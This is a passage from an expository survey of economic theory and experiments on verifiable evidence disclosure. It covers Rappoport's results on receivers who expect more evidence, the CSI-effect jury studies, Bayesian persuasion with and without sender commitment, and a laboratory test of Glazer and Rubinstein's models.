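Starting from the bottom can also fail with infinitely many types, but Jiang gives a condition under which it works and an equilibrium exists. A set of types is *connected* if we can get from any member to any other in finitely many steps, where at each step one of the two types can imitate the other. The condition is that every connected set contains only finitely many types who cannot imitate anyone else in it. This holds when the sender has amounts of evidence in several dimensions, and when the evidence is a sequence that the sender can cut short. It does not hold in the example above if some senders are honest,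 because infinitely many honest types then cannot imitate anyone. An equilibrium might still exist in that case, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

When the state is either good or bad, the pooled sets also do not depend on how strongly the receiver reacts to what she learns, as long as her action rises with the probability of the good state. Ranking groups by that probability then gives the same order as ranking them by her action.

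In Jiang's hedge-fund model, each week's return is high or low, and high returns are more common if the fund's strategy is successful. The manager can leave out early weeks but cannot pick out only the good ones. Taken at face value, a record is judged only by its number of high returns minus its number of low ones, so it looks best if it starts where this difference is greatest. In equilibrium, the record he shows always goes back at least that far, or at least to the earlier starting point if two tie.

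Sometimes the manager goes back further still and includes early low returns that he could have hidden. For some funds, every possible starting point gives more low returns than high ones. If these funds all showed nothing, investors would think so badly of silence that a fund with only slightly more low returns than high ones would do better to show its whole record. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, some managers therefore reveal records that look worse than silence at face value, and investors respond in the same way to these records and to silence. Shin's managers reported a single failure for the same reason.

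## Does a receiver who expects more evidence respond less favourably?

A prosecutor can influence who sits on the jury, though not what his investigators find. Two jurors might agree on how strong every possible case is but disagree about how much evidence prosecutors usually have. If the prosecutor shows no laboratory tests, the juror who expects them in most cases has more reason to suspect that the results were unfavorable. Rappoport identifies exactly which differences in beliefs make a receiver more skeptical.

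### Comparing two beliefs

When there is only one kind of evidence, to expect more of it is to think the sender more likely to have it. With several kinds the comparison is less obvious, since one juror may expect more DNA evidence and fewer witnesses than another. Rappoport's definition therefore compares only types that can pass for one another. A belief f has *more evidence* than a belief g if, whenever type t can pass for type t′,

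f(t)g(t′) ≥ f(t′)g(t).

If all the probabilities are positive, this means the probability of t divided by the probability of t′ is at least as high under f as under g. The definition doesn't restrict how likely a prosecutor with only DNA evidence is relative to one with only a witness, because neither can pass for the other. It also doesn't depend on the values of the types.

Rappoport's theorem concerns the receiver-optimal equilibrium and has two directions:

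- If f has more evidence than g, every type that both beliefs consider possible gets an action under f that is no higher than under g. This is true whatever the receiver's preferences.
- Suppose f and g consider the same types possible. If every type gets no higher an action under f than under g for all receiver preferences, then f has more evidence than g.

The second direction needs the condition about possible types because the definition also restricts the probabilities of types that one of the beliefs rules out, and those probabilities may not affect any action. "All receiver preferences" means all those in the model, where the receiver's payoff from each type is a smooth, strictly concave function of her action with a single peak. Within these limits, any type can be more valuable than any other.

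### More proof in Dye's model

In the earlier example, workers worth $10, $20 and $30 an hour were equally common, half of each kind could prove their worth, and the employer paid workers who showed no proof $17.50. There are therefore four types, since workers without proof count as a single type, which has probability 1/2 and is worth $20 on average. Each of the three types with proof has probability 1/6.

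Suppose the employer comes to believe that three-quarters of workers have proof. All four types now have probability 1/4, so each type with proof is now more likely relative to the type without proof. Workers who can prove they are worth $10 still stay silent, and silent workers now earn $15, the average of $20 and $10. Workers who prove a value of $20 or $30 earn the same as before.

Jung and Kwon found in 1988 that a receiver responds less favourably to silence when the sender is more likely to have evidence. In Dye's model, this happens because workers who hide their proof are worth less on average than workers who have none, and a receiver who expects more evidence thinks a silent worker is more likely to be hiding proof.

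The theorem also applies when the employer is more optimistic about the workers. Suppose the employer thinks that a quarter of workers have no proof, half can prove they are worth $30, an eighth can prove $20 and an eighth can prove $10. The average worker is now worth $23.75 instead of $20. But each type with proof is again more likely relative to the type without proof, so a worker who stays silent must earn no more than before, and earns about $16.67.

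If the workers themselves have changed, their average wage rises from $20 to $23.75, because average wages equal average values. If only the employer's belief has changed, their average wage falls to about $19.44. The theorem is about the second comparison, which holds the sender's true evidence fixed. This comparison is the relevant one for a prosecutor choosing between jurors, because his choice does not affect the evidence he has.

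### Why a higher expected amount is not enough

Suppose one juror thinks a prosecutor is equally likely to have zero, one or two laboratory reports. Another thinks the probabilities are 30, 20 and 50 per cent. The second juror expects more reports on average, and thinks the prosecutor is more likely to have at least one and more likely to have two. But she does not expect more evidence in Rappoport's sense, because she gives one report a lower probability relative to none than the first juror does.

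Suppose the case is worth 1 with no reports, 0 with one and 1 with two, perhaps because the second report explains away the first. A prosecutor with two reports shows both, and a prosecutor with one hides it. The first juror then values silence at 1/2 and the second at 0.6, so a silent prosecutor does better with the second juror, who expects more reports.

The second direction of the theorem is that such preferences exist whenever the condition fails. To prove it, Rappoport takes a pair of types that violates the condition and constructs preferences under which the two types pool and the imitator is worth less than the type he imitates. The imitator has less relative weight under f, so f leads to a higher action.

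### Several kinds of evidence

The simple argument for Dye's model assumes that, within a pooled set, types with more evidence are worth less. This assumption fails in the software example from Rappoport's 2018 draft. Entrepreneurs who claim to have no usable test results are worth 3 if the claim is true, 0 if they are hiding bad reviews, and 1 if they are hiding both bad reviews and a tutorial. When all the outcomes are equally likely, they receive 4/3.

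Now suppose she learns that the test and the engineers are better than she thought. She gives probability 1/12 to no usable results, 1/6 to bad reviews alone, 1/4 to a tutorial and 1/2 to good reviews. This belief has more evidence than the original one. It shifts probability from no usable results to bad reviews, which lowers the value of the pooled set, and from bad reviews to tutorials, which raises it.

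Rappoport finds the overall effect by pooling the types in stages. The type with bad reviews is worth less than the type with no results, so these two pool first, with an average value of 3/2 under the original belief. The type with a tutorial is worth 1, less than 3/2, so it joins them next.

We can split the change in belief in the same way. The tutorial's share of the pooled set rises from 1/3 to 1/2, at the expense of a pair worth more, so the average falls from 4/3 to 5/4. Within the pair, the share of bad reviews rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This lowers the pair's value from 3/2 to 1 and the average for the whole set to 1. (The draft gives 6/5, but its own probabilities give 1.)

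The general proof ranks the types in a pooled set from lowest to highest by the ratio of their probability under f to their probability under g. Because f has more evidence, a type can pass only for types that rank no higher than it does. The lowest-ranked types, however many we take, therefore form a lower contour subset.

Rappoport then merges neighboring types wherever values fall along the ranking. He treats each merged group as a single type with the group's average value, and repeats this until no more mergers are possible. Each merger combines groups whose values fall as their relative weight under f rises, so moving from g to f can only lower the average.

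If more than one group remained at the end, their values would rise along the ranking, so the first group would be a lower contour subset with a lower value than the whole set. But pooled sets in the receiver-optimal equilibrium have no such subsets, so the process must end with a single group.

The theorem holds for every receiver preference in the model because, although her preferences determine which types pool, all the resulting sets have the property required for the proof. The pooled sets may also differ between f and g, so Rappoport moves gradually from one belief to the other. While the sets stay the same, their values can only fall. When two sets merge, their values are equal, so no type's action jumps.

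*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) reports a similar result for a sender who selects what to show from a dataset of unknown size. A receiver who expects a larger dataset thinks a given message is more likely to have been selected from one. This hurts senders with little data, because the receiver is skeptical of them even when they are truthful.

### Other equilibria can behave differently

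The theorem can fail outside the receiver-optimal equilibrium. The earlier example with three equally likely types worth 0, 10 and −5 has an equilibrium in which all three pool and receive 5/3.

Suppose the receiver now gives probability 0.4 to each of the types worth 10 and −5, and 0.2 to the type worth 0. The receiver then expects more evidence, because both types that can imitate the type worth 0 have become more likely relative to it, and their probabilities relative to each other have not changed. But if all types still pool, they now receive 2, so expecting more evidence makes the receiver respond more favourably.

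In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, where only the types worth 10 and −5 pool, every type receives the same action under either belief. Under full pooling, the action depends on the belief because the pool also includes a type worth 0. The other two types have a positive average value, so moving weight to them from the type worth 0 raises the value of the pool.

### Honest senders

The theorem implies that strategic senders do better when the receiver thinks more senders are honest, in the sense of always showing all their evidence. A strategic sender can imitate an honest sender who has the same evidence or less, but an honest sender cannot imitate anyone. Expecting more senders to be honest therefore counts as expecting less evidence.

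In the software example, the payment for claiming to have no results rose from 4/3 to 7/4 when half of the entrepreneurs were honest. If three-quarters are honest, it rises to about 2.17. Dziuda found this effect of honesty for a particular evidence structure, and Rappoport shows that it holds for every evidence structure in his model.

The 2018 draft also considers *unbiased* senders, who have the same preferences as the receiver. A police officer might disclose everything because he cannot hide evidence, or because he wants the court to reach the right decision. Rappoport finds that both kinds of officer get the same outcomes in the receiver-optimal equilibrium.

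An unbiased officer reveals all his evidence if it deserves a lower action than a biased officer with the same evidence would get. If it deserves a higher action, he wants the highest action he can get, just as the biased officer does. Cheap talk is different. Rappoport reports that Kim and Pogach found that a receiver who hears only cheap talk may prefer either honest or unbiased senders, depending on the details of the model.

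In another extension, the receiver is unsure which way the sender is biased. Each sender then wants her to think he has the opposite bias. For example, an officer who wants a conviction benefits if the court suspects him of protecting the defendant, because it will then suspect that his silence hides incriminating evidence.

### Should an investor ask for an early report?

An entrepreneur's evidence arrives over time. An investor could ask for a report before all the evidence has arrived, or wait until she has to decide. Early reports might help her because the entrepreneur doesn't yet know what evidence he will end up with.

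Rappoport studies this with two rounds of disclosure. The sender never loses evidence, but he cannot prove when he got it. His early evidence can rule out some final outcomes, but it does not change the relative probabilities of the rest. The receiver acts after the second round and cares only about the final evidence.

Suppose a startup is worth nothing without a prototype, $10 million with an untested prototype and $4 million with one that has failed a test. The founder can show the prototype and hide the failed test. At an early meeting, a third of founders have nothing, a third have an untested prototype and a third have a prototype that has failed. By the final meeting, a founder who had nothing is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. A founder who had an untested prototype has an even chance of having a failed one, and a founder whose prototype had failed is in the same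 position as before.

If every founder with a prototype showed it at the early meeting, three-quarters of them would have a failed test by the final meeting, and the investor would pay $5.5 million for the prototype. But if a founder showed nothing early and produced a prototype later, the investor would put the chance of a failed test at only one-half and pay $7 million. Founders with prototypes would therefore rather wait. When they all wait, the investor learns nothing from the early meeting and pays about $5.9 million for a prototype, the same as she would have paid without that meeting.

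Early disclosure hurts the sender because it leads the receiver to expect more evidence later, which makes her more skeptical of what the sender then shows. Rappoport proves that the receiver never gains from early reports if the evidence has the *unique evidence path property*. Under this property, if a type can pass for two others, one of those two can pass for the other, so each body of evidence can be reached by only one path. For instance, a founder with a failed test must have had a prototype first.

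Customer reviews don't have this property, because someone with one good review and one bad one could have received either first. When the property fails, Rappoport shows that an early report can help the receiver for some beliefs and preferences. An example in Rappoport's draft applies to a founder who receives at most two reviews. His product is worth the number of good reviews minus the number of bad ones, so he shows good reviews and hides bad ones.

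Suppose that at the early meeting he is equally likely to have no reviews, one good, one bad, two good or two bad, and half as likely to have one of each. By the final meeting, every collection that includes his early reviews is equally likely. Now consider a founder who shows a single good review at the final meeting:

- If he also showed it at the early meeting, the chance that he is hiding a bad review is 5/7, so the investor values the product at 2/7.
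- If he showed nothing at the early meeting, the chance is 3/4, because he may have begun with a bad review. She then values the product at 1/4.

A founder who has a good review early therefore gains by showing it. The investor gains too, because without the early meeting she would use the same estimate, 3/11, for both groups. The gain is small and depends on mixed reviews being rare at first. If all six collections were equally likely, as in the draft, founders with a good review would prefer to wait.

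The draft also considers a separate investor who provides seed funding after the first report. The founder may then disclose evidence early, even if it can be reached by only one path, because the seed funding compensates him for greater skepticism later. But he still discloses less than the seed investor would like because he is concerned about later funding.

### Do jurors who expect forensic evidence convict less often?

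Rappoport's theorem implies that prosecutors should avoid jurors who expect them to have a lot of evidence. As support, he cites research on the "CSI effect", named after a television drama about forensic investigators. He says this research shows that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

The study he cites reached a more limited conclusion. Kim, Barak and Shelton (2009), in *Examining the "CSI-Effect" in the Cases of Circumstantial Evidence and Eyewitness Testimony*, analyzed questionnaires from 1,027 people summoned for jury duty in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Watching CSI dramas had no direct effect on the verdicts they said they would give, but it had an indirect effect when the prosecution had only circumstantial evidence. Viewers often expected more scientific evidence, and these expectations made them less willing to convict without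 it. Kim and colleagues found no indirect effect when the prosecution relied only on eyewitnesses.

The same researchers then surveyed 1,219 people summoned for jury duty in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. In *An Indirect-Effects Model of Mediated Adjudication*, Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) report that 58 per cent expected some scientific evidence in every criminal case, 42 per cent expected DNA evidence in every criminal case, and 89 per cent expected it in rape cases.

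The survey gave respondents the legal instructions on reasonable doubt and asked what verdict they would be likely to reach in various cases. The table shows their answers for cases in which the prosecution presents no scientific evidence. The remaining respondents were unsure or did not answer.

| Type of case | Evidence presented | Guilty or probably guilty | Not guilty or probably not guilty |
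|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | Eyewitnesses | 28.7% | 18.8% |
| Any crime | Circumstantial only | 9.2% | 41.0% |
| Murder | Witnesses | 36.8% | 18.2% |
| Murder | Circumstantial only | 12.2% | 36.1% |
| Rape | The complainant or other witnesses | 21.1% | 27.1% |

Shelton and colleagues compared the likely verdicts of CSI viewers and other respondents in 13 scenarios and found no significant difference in any of them. In the earlier Washtenaw survey, the two groups had differed in four of the 13. Shelton and colleagues therefore call the CSI effect a myth, at least as prosecutors describe it. They add that research on state courts had found no increase in acquittal rates attributable to the effect.

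They suggest that jurors' high expectations come from a broader "tech effect", in which people have become more familiar with technology and its use in solving crimes. For seven kinds of crime and seven kinds of evidence, they tested whether various habits predicted what jurors expected to see. Watching crime and justice programs of all kinds was a significant predictor in 32 of the 49 combinations, having a cell phone with internet access in 19, and watching CSI-type dramas in only 10.

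An experiment also found little effect on verdicts. In *The CSI Effect and the impact of DNA evidence on mock jurors*, Klentz, Chapman and Winters (2020) gave 178 college students a breaking-and-entering case with incriminating DNA evidence, exonerating DNA evidence or no DNA evidence. Before deliberating, students who watched a lot of crime drama gave lower ratings of guilt than the others when the DNA evidence was exonerating or absent. But the two groups' verdicts did not differ, and the deliberations showed little sign of a CSI effect.

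The theorem is about what jurors expect, not what they watch, so these findings do not test it directly. The closest evidence is the link between expectations and verdicts that Kim and colleagues found in circumstantial cases. The link has the predicted sign, but people who expect more forensic evidence may also differ in other ways, such as how much proof they require. The surveys also did not establish whether jurors suspected the prosecution of hiding unfavorable results, and someone may refuse to convict on circumstantial evidence simply because it is weak.

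Many lawyers and judges nevertheless believe in the CSI effect. Shelton and colleagues cite a survey in which 79 per cent of prosecutors, defense attorneys and judges thought forensic television programs had influenced jury decisions. Some prosecutors now present "negative evidence" to explain why they have no test results, for example by suggesting that taxpayers cannot afford the tests. If jurors accept the explanation, they expect the prosecution to have less evidence, which by the theorem is what a prosecutor should want.

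## What changes when the sender chooses which evidence will exist?

In most of the models so far, chance determines what evidence the sender holds, and he chooses only what to show. But prosecutors choose which forensic tests to order, and drug companies design their own trials. Such a sender may be able to commit, before he knows the facts, to a way of producing information and to reporting whatever it shows. This is easy to confuse with receiver commitment, in which the receiver commits to how she will respond to each message.

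### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain sender commitment with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge dislikes wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she is willing to convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. At the start, neither the prosecutor nor the judge knows whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, the judge sees his choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

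Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that fully reveals who is guilty leads to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, so after an incriminating result she considers guilt exactly 50 per cent likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts at that probability, and convictions therefore rise from 30 to 60 per cent of cases.

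No investigation can lead to conviction in more than 60 per cent of cases. Bayes's rule requires the judge's beliefs to average out to the prior probability of guilt, 0.3, and she convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 of cases. In general, the most the sender can get from any investigation is called his *commitment payoff*. We can find it by plotting his payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. The commitment payoff is the height of this curve at the prior.

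The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, as she would by acquitting everyone. If she could commit to convict only on conclusive proof, the prosecutor would choose an investigation that reveals whether the defendant is guilty, and she would never make a mistake. The equivalence theorem does not rule out this gain from her commitment because it treats the sender's evidence as fixed.

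Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that sender commitment is often realistic. The United States Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals consider only randomized trials that researchers registered in advance. A duty to report is unnecessary if the receiver knows which investigation the sender carried out and he cannot forge the result, because she can then treat silence as the worst result, as in unraveling. But some senders know the facts before they choose what to prove, and others investigate in private.

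### When the sender already knows the facts

In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) ask when an informed sender can get his commitment payoff just by disclosing evidence. The sender can prove any true statement about the state, however vague, and the receiver chooses from a finite set of actions.

If guilt and innocence are the only states, the prosecutor cannot do it. He would have to be vague about three in seven innocent defendants and prove the innocence of the rest. But once he knows a defendant is innocent, he prefers the message more likely to lead to a conviction, so he would be vague about every innocent defendant. The judge would then acquit whenever the prosecutor was vague. In equilibrium, the prosecutor wins only the 30 per cent of cases in which he can prove guilt.

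More detailed facts can help the prosecutor. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and each innocent defendant was equally likely to be at any of seven places away from the crime scene. The prosecutor can prove where a defendant was not, and he rules out the same four places whenever he can. He can do this for the 30 guilty defendants and for the 30 innocent ones who were at one of the other three places. The judge is then half sure of guilt and convicts. The prosecutor cannot do this for the remaining 40 defendants, because each was at one of the four places. He wins 60 per cent of cases without any commitment.

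With six places instead of seven, he could leave only two open, and he would win about 53 per cent. Titova and Zhang show that when the receiver has two actions, this shortfall shrinks to zero as each state becomes less likely. With a continuum of states, each with probability zero, there is no shortfall.

Their general result is that the sender can get his commitment payoff in equilibrium if and only if some plan that achieves it has two properties:

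- *Incentive compatibility*: in every state, the sender gets at least as much as he would by proving that state.
- *Determinism*: in every state, the receiver takes one particular action for certain.

Incentive compatibility is necessary because the sender can always prove the state. Determinism is necessary because an outcome in which the receiver takes different actions in the same state cannot be an equilibrium that gives the sender his commitment payoff. If the receiver does not randomize, the different actions must follow different messages, and the sender would do better to drop the messages that lead to worse actions for him. If she does randomize, she is indifferent between the actions, and he would get more from a plan in which she always chose the one he prefers.

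Titova and Zhang use an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, rescaled here, in which a customer has three choices. A product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 48. The customer buys the premium version if she expects quality of at least 32, the basic version if she expects at least 16 but less than 32, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 3 from a premium sale and 1 from a basic one. His best plan groups qualities from 8 to 11 with those from 21 to 48. This group averages exactly 32, so the customer buys the premium version. Qualities from 11 to 21 average 16 and lead to basic sales, and those below 8 lead to none. No seller could earn more by proving his exact quality, so the plan is an equilibrium. It earns about 2.08 on average, compared with 1.33 if every seller proved his quality.

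### When the sender investigates in private

A company that commissions studies may not know what they will find, and the regulator may not know how many it has commissioned. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) study a sender who can run at least one experiment, but only he knows how many he can run. He designs the experiments, sees the results and discloses whichever results he likes. They show that if his preferences are state-independent, some equilibrium still gives him his full commitment payoff.

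In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if she is at least three-quarters sure it is good. A seller who could commit would use a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass a third of the time. A pass would leave the buyer exactly three-quarters sure, so the seller would make a sale two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose the seller tests in private. Half of all sellers can run one test, a quarter two, an eighth three, and so on. If they all repeated the same test as often as they could and showed any pass they got, half of the bad products would pass at least once. After seeing a pass, the buyer would be only two-thirds sure that the product is good, so she would refuse to buy.

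The seller therefore uses a harder test, which bad products pass only one time in five. With the repetitions, a third of bad products pass at least once, and the buyer is again three-quarters sure that the product is good. If she knew he had run the test only once, a pass would make her five-sixths sure. She discounts it because he may be hiding failures, and the harder test offsets that discount.

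The seller might still want to switch to an easier test. In equilibrium, the buyer deters him by refusing to buy if he shows her any other test. Arieli and Stewart call such a response a *punishing action*. It must be optimal for the receiver under some belief, and in every state the sender must like it no better than any action in his commitment plan. If his preferences are state-independent, a punishing action always exists, because the action he likes least in the plan qualifies. If they depend on the state, there may be none, and Arieli and Stewart give an example in which the sender then cannot get his commitment payoff.

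The result is more fragile if some senders cannot run any experiment. These senders have to stay silent, and silence must lead to the worst action in the plan, because otherwise other senders would hide bad results. With state-independent preferences, the commitment payoff is then attainable only if, in every state, the plan assigns that action with at least the probability that the sender has no experiment. Under the seller's plan, buyers never refuse a good product, so he cannot attain his commitment payoff if there is any chance that he has no test.

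### Must the receiver believe conclusive proof?

Arieli and Stewart's main result does not restrict what the receiver believes after an unexpected disclosure, so the buyer may refuse a product even if the seller shows her a test that only good products can pass. This does not matter much in the example, because good products sell anyway, but in other cases the equilibrium depends on it.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run more in private and hide their results. The model requires the receiver to believe conclusive proof. The motivating example is drug companies, which must register some trials but can run others after approval. The paper cites a finding that only 41 per cent of 4,209 trials due to report results to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year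 limit.

In a retelling of one of their examples, a hospital decides how much to order of a drug that works with probability 1/4. It orders three batches if the drug is at least two-thirds likely to work, two if the chance is at least one-third but below two-thirds, and none if it is lower. The drug's maker wants to sell as many batches as possible. Its best public trial is one that working drugs always pass and other drugs pass two times in three. On average, 150 of every 200 such drugs pass, and 50 of those work. A drug that passes therefore has a one-third chance of working, so the hospital orders two batches, and the maker sells 1.5 on average across all trial results.

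After a pass, the company would not want another trial if it had to report the result. With a conclusive trial, it would sell three batches one time in three and none otherwise, for an average of one instead of the two it sells without the trial. But if it could hide a bad result, it would still sell two batches after a failure, and the average would rise to 2⅓.

Suppose half of all companies can run a second trial in private. Of the 150 drugs that passed, these companies can prove that 25 work. Only 25 of the other 125 work (20 per cent), so the hospital orders none of those 125. The plan fails even for companies that could not run a second trial, because the hospital suspects they may have hidden one. Dai and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium gives the company its commitment payoff either.

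They call a belief *credible* if the sender could not gain by proving any state that the receiver still considers possible. The hospital's belief of one-third is not credible, because a company with a working drug would gain by proving it. For a broad class of problems in which states and actions can be ranked from low to high, Dai and colleagues reach two conclusions:

- If the best public experiment leads only to credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives the sender his commitment payoff, however uncertain the receiver is about his private experiments.
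- If it leads to a belief that is not credible, there are forms of uncertainty under which every equilibrium gives him less.

The proof of the second result compares senders who can run different numbers of experiments. A sender with one extra experiment can copy the strategy of a sender without it, then use the extra experiment to learn the state and disclose it only when that helps. If equilibrium payoffs were close to the commitment payoff and enough different numbers of experiments were likely, the gains from each extra experiment would add up to more than the sender could possibly earn.

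If the receiver knows how many experiments the sender can run, the sender gets his commitment payoff in every equilibrium. He can use up his private experiments on uninformative tests and show the receiver all the results, which proves that he has hidden nothing. If the receiver is nearly certain of the number, some equilibrium gives the sender close to this payoff.

The prosecutor's plan meets the credibility condition. The judge either knows that the defendant is innocent or convicts, and a conviction is the prosecutor's best outcome. The two papers' results are also consistent once both use the same kind of equilibrium. Arieli and Stewart show that their result still holds when the receiver must believe conclusive evidence, provided that she can still punish each unexpected disclosure with an action that fits the evidence. With state-independent preferences, this condition is equivalent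 to credibility. The result in the hospital example therefore depends on whether the hospital could plausibly ignore proof that a drug works. Milgrom thought a buyer would be foolish to ignore precise and relevant proof, and by that standard the company gets only part of its commitment payoff when trials are private.

### Whose best equilibrium?

These papers mainly study how well the sender can do in his best equilibrium. Truth-leaning instead selects the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, and the outcomes can be very different. In the example with seven places, there is another equilibrium in which the judge convicts only if the prosecutor rules out all seven. She never makes a mistake, and he wins 30 per cent of cases instead of 60. Titova and Zhang point out that full revelation is always an equilibrium in their model.

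A preference for telling the whole truth would lead to this second equilibrium. A prosecutor who can prove guilt completely would do so, since that wins a conviction. Only prosecutors of innocent defendants would then rule out just four places, so the judge would acquit on that evidence.

This conflict does not arise in the dean's problem. Her loss is the square of her error, so the average salary equals the average value in every equilibrium. If the sender's payoff is the salary itself, he therefore has the same expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium before he learns his type, as Hart and colleagues note. For the same reason, such a sender could not gain by committing to an experiment.

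The conflict therefore arises only with other payoffs. If a professor's utility were the square root of his salary, his expected utility would be about 7.75 when nobody showed a letter and everyone earned 60, but about 7.68 in the truth-leaning equilibrium, where a quarter of professors earn 90 and the rest earn 50. Before learning his type, he would prefer that nobody ever showed a letter. If his utility were the square of his salary, his expected utility would be 3,600 without letters and 3,900 in the truth-leaning equilibrium, so he would agree with the dean. The truth-leaning salaries are the same in both cases because they depend only on how he ranks salaries. The prosecutor's conflict with the judge arises because the judge's decision jumps when her belief that the defendant is guilty reaches one-half, instead of changing gradually with that belief.

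Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, argue against always selecting the sender's best equilibrium or always selecting the receiver's. In one of their examples, a centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the country, with each equally likely to be better. He can prove which one is better or stay silent. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. If he always stays silent, she re-elects him. In her best equilibrium, she always learns which challenger is better and he always loses. This requires her to respond to silence by believing that one particular challenger is at least 90 per cent likely to be better, although the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases.

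Their alternative is to ask whether some group of types could announce a joint change of message. An equilibrium fails this test if every member of the group would gain once the receiver interprets the change correctly, and no type outside the group is both able and willing to make it. The incumbent could announce that he will stay silent whatever he knows. Silence would then give the voter no reason to favor either challenger, so she would re-elect him. Her best equilibrium therefore fails this test.

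The sender's best equilibrium can fail too. Suppose a product has high or low quality and an irrelevant feature, A or B, with all four combinations equally likely. The seller's payoff is √p − 8(q − 1/2)², where p is the buyer's probability of high quality and q is her probability of feature A. He wants her to think quality is high but loses if she learns anything about the feature. If no seller proves anything, each gets about 0.71, which is the highest payoff a seller can expect before learning his type. But sellers with high-quality products could jointly announce that they will prove their quality and nothing else, and each would get 1. Sellers with low-quality products would then get 0, and the average payoff would fall to 0.5.

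Gieczewski and Titova show that in evidence games, every truth-leaning outcome passes their test. It is the only outcome that does, unless two different groups of types have exactly the same value. For example, if no professor shows a letter and everyone earns 60, the professors with an acceptance could announce that they will all show it. Only they can do so, and each would earn 90. The senders' incentives thus support the equilibrium that is best for the dean.

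The test rules out neither of the prosecutor's equilibria, because in both he already wins whenever the defendant is guilty. He loses only when the defendant is innocent, and no joint announcement about those cases alone could persuade the judge to convict.

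## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 and 2006 models predict that if a decision depends on whether the combined value of two facts is high enough, and the receiver will see only one of them, her best outcome is the same whether she or the sender chooses which one she sees. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested this in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*.

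### One card out of two

In each round, a sender received two cards, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. He told the receiver what both cards were, truthfully or not, and she accepted or rejected. He earned a point whenever she accepted. She earned a point if she accepted a good hand or rejected a bad one. There were three treatments:

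- In the *baseline*, she saw neither card.
- In *Receiver-Verifies*, she heard his claim and then chose one card to see.
- In *Sender-Reveals*, he chose the card she saw.

The 540 participants each played 30 rounds of one treatment, keeping the same role but changing partners at random. All three treatments used the same card draws, so luck in the draws could not explain differences between them.

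In the baseline, theory predicts that the sender's words do not help the receiver. With a threshold of 11, 45 of the 81 possible hands are bad, so she should reject everyone, which is a mistake 44 per cent of the time. If she can see one card, her best rule is to accept hands that contain a 7 or higher. This wrongly accepts 12 hands, such as 7 and 3, and wrongly rejects three: 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and two 6s. Burdea and colleagues find 15 L's that do not overlap, so no rule can make fewer than 15 mistakes. With a threshold of 9, the best rule accepts hands that contain a 6 or higher and makes nine mistakes.

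The receivers could not commit, but both treatments with evidence have an equilibrium with this outcome. Both also have equilibria that are worse for the receiver. In Receiver-Verifies, she can always ignore the sender's words and check a card at random, which limits her error rate to 25 per cent when the threshold is 11. In one equilibrium of Sender-Reveals, senders with good hands show their lower card, senders with bad hands show their higher card, and she rejects everyone. She is then wrong 44 per cent of the time, the same as with no evidence. In theory, therefore, she has some reason to prefer choosing the card herself.

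The table shows how often receivers made the wrong decision. The last column shows how often they would have been wrong if they had responded as well as possible to what senders actually did.

| Threshold | Treatment | Predicted in her best equilibrium | Observed | Best response to actual senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Baseline | 44% | 48% | 37% |
| 11 | Receiver-Verifies | 19% | 22% | 15% |
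| 11 | Sender-Reveals | 19% | 23% | 17% |
| 9 | Baseline | 34% | 36% | 28% |
| 9 | Receiver-Verifies | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| 9 | Sender-Reveals | 11% | 17% | 11% |

Seeing one card cut the error rate by more than half. The models predict equal error rates in the two treatments with evidence, and the difference between them was not statistically significant at either threshold. But receivers did slightly better at both thresholds when they chose the card, and each treatment had only eight independent groups of players, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Error rates were significantly above the prediction in Sender-Reveals but not in Receiver-Verifies.

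### Similar results from different behaviour

Senders behaved much as the equilibrium requires. In Sender-Reveals, when the threshold was 11, senders who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96 per cent of the time. Receivers mostly accepted high cards and rejected low ones, but they accepted middle cards too often. They accepted a 6 more than 40 per cent of the time, although most hands showing a 6 were bad.

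Receivers who chose the card behaved differently. In the best equilibrium, the receiver sees a card of 7 or higher whenever the sender has one, for example because she always checks the higher claim. Receivers checked the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time, and none did so every time. They seemed to be trying to catch liars. They found a false claim in 30 per cent of cases and rejected 95 per cent of those hands, but they usually accepted the hand when the claim matched the card, even if the card was low. Burdea and colleagues suggest that choosing the card may have given receivers an illusion of control.

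The effects of these two approaches largely cancelled out. The table gives acceptance rates when the threshold was 11.

| Hand | Number of games | Sender-Reveals | Receiver-Verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, with a 7 or higher | 218 | 68% | 44% |
| Bad, without one | 591 | 14% | 23% |
| Good, with a 7 or higher | 580 | 87% | 88% |
| Good, without one | 51 | 43% | 69% |

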